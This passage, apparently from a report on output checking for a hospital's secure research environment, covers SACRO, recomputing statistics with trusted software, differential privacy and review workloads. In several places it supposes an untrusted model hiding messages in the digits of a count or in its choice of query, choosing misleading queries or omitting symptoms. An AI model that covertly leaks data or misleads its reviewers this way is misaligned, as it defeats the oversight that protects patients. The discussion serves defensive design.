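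Software can make some checks more consistent. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) introduced SACRO, which gives researchers modified versions of the commands they normally use to make tables and fit statistical models. When a researcher runs one, SACRO calculates the result, applies the environment's rules and reports whether the result passes, fails or needs review. A human checker then sees the result with any problem cells highlighted.

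The Grampian Data Safe Haven, a Scottish research environment, tried SACRO on files from past projects. Smith, Albashir and colleagues report in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)* that it was as accurate as a human checker. They do not say how many files the trial covered or how many errors either made, so the result is encouraging but hard to interpret.

Software is likely to do better than people on rules that require calculation. For example, one very large value may account for most of a total, so that the total almost reveals it. Green, Ritchie and Smith note that a person can hardly ever detect this from the output alone, whereas a program with access to the data can calculate it. Statistics Netherlands also uses software to check files as researchers submit them. The software looks for numbers below 10 and for encrypted values, such as postal codes, that researchers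 must decrypt before release (Bär, Kuin and Verkooijen, 2026, *Output checking*).

None of these programs tries to decode hidden messages in prose. The Grampian trial used outputs from ordinary research projects, so it is no evidence that SACRO could catch a model that deliberately hides data.

### Recomputing results with trusted software

For statistics, the hospital can use standard statistical software instead of the model to do the calculation. The model proposes a query, such as the number of severe reactions in each age group. A member of staff reads the query, and the software runs it on the records. The model then cannot hide a message in the last digit of a count or understate the number of reactions.

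The model can still choose a misleading query. For example, it might exclude everyone who stopped taking the drug within a month, which would remove many of the patients with severe side effects. The staff therefore have to check that the query answers the right question. The model can also encode a message in its choice of query, but if it must pick from a list of 64 approved queries, it can send at most 6 bits this way.

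Recomputing is worthwhile for any number that someone will publish or use to make a decision. It can also help with case summaries, even though no standard program can write the whole summary. The model could fill in a form with the patient's drugs, and a trusted program could compare that list with the prescription record and add known side effects from a reference database. The model then couldn't leave out a side effect that the database contains, but the model could still omit a symptom that a doctor had recorded only in free text.

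### Releasing a model trained on the records

If the hospital fine-tunes a model on its patient records, another hospital may ask for a copy. The new weights are also an output, because they may reveal records from the training data. Eight billion weights at 16 bits each hold 128 billion bits, so the capacity calculation gives no useful limit on what could leak. A reviewer also can't read the weights as they would a table. In 2021, *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* reported that research environments had no mature processes for checking such models.

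ONS now avoids the problem by banning exports of model files. Its researchers can use machine learning inside the environment, but only to produce tables, charts, reports or code. According to Brännvall and colleagues, Findata, the Finnish authority for the reuse of health data, instead asks applicants to complete a questionnaire about how they built the model and how they will use it. One of the many questions is about attack testing.

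The most common attack test is membership inference, in which the tester observes how the model behaves on a record and guesses whether that record was in the training data. If the guesses are clearly better than chance, the model is leaking information. If they are not, the model may be safe, the test may be too weak, or the model may reveal memorised records only after a trigger.

Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a test that wrongly flags 1 record in 1,000. On 1,000 training records, it would raise about one flag by chance even if the model leaked nothing. Three or more flags would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the test could easily miss a leak that affects two or three patients. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines of July 2026 set a much stricter standard, which also applies to AI models. Data can count as anonymous only if the risk of re-identification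 is insignificant for every individual.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The training software limits the influence of each person's data and adds random noise. If *D* is the training data, *D*′ is the same data without one person, *A* is the training process and *S* is any set of possible results, the basic version requires

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]$$

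and the same with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose an attacker starts out 50% sure that a certain patient was in the training data. With ε = 1, seeing the weights can make the attacker at most 73% sure. With ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%, which is almost no guarantee, although the actual leak may be much smaller.

The guarantee does not depend on the supplier's honesty, provided the hospital uses trusted training software. The hospital also has to check what the guarantee covers, because if it protects single records, the value for a patient with ten records is 10ε. Strong protection makes a model less precise. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said which values of ε are acceptable.

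The risk is easier to assess for small models. A regression with a few coefficients, trained on thousands of patients, leaves little room for details about one person. Smith and colleagues could predict with high accuracy when a model built from decision trees posed a greater disclosure risk than necessary. Green and colleagues say in their guide that specialists largely agree about clearly safe and clearly unsafe models, but that most models probably fall in between.

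A hospital that wants to share a large language model can keep the weights and answer other hospitals' queries instead. It can then limit the number of queries, restrict the answers to fixed choices and shut the service down if someone discovers a new attack. It cannot recall weights it has already released. A query service can still leak information. Brännvall and colleagues note that some attacks work even when the model returns only a label.

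### Does review take too long?

Researchers often complain about waiting for their results. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that, of 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, checkers answered 49% within two days and 91% within seven. An answer could be a request for changes, so some results took longer to release. The review itself took much less time. Of 75 reviews that checkers timed, about 55% took less than 10 minutes and about 95% less than 30.

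Other services have been slower. ONS once told researchers to expect to wait five working days, with the count starting again whenever they replied to a question. During a period of high demand, ONS asked them to allow at least ten.

Sorting outputs by risk can shorten the review queue. Alves and Ritchie, in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, estimate from experience that 80% to 90% of outputs are routine. Software or staff with little training can handle these, which leaves experienced checkers more time for unusual cases. Norway's microdata.no releases only results that a program can approve, and it initially required at least 1,000 observations per table. LISSY, an automated service for income and wealth research, handled 73,000 jobs in 2018, and its small staff reviewed only some of them.

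The hospital could likewise let a program release fixed-choice forms and recomputed tables, and reserve human reviewers for prose and code. It can also release less by having doctors read the case summaries on screens inside the isolated network, which then do not need to pass through the gateway.

This would save a lot of work. Two checkers who each spent 10 minutes on 2,000 summaries a month would need about 667 hours, roughly the work of four full-time staff. If only 40 research reports went out each month, and each checker spent 30 minutes on every report, they would need 40 hours. The OpenSAFELY timings are for research results, and careful review of prose from an untrusted model would probably take longer.
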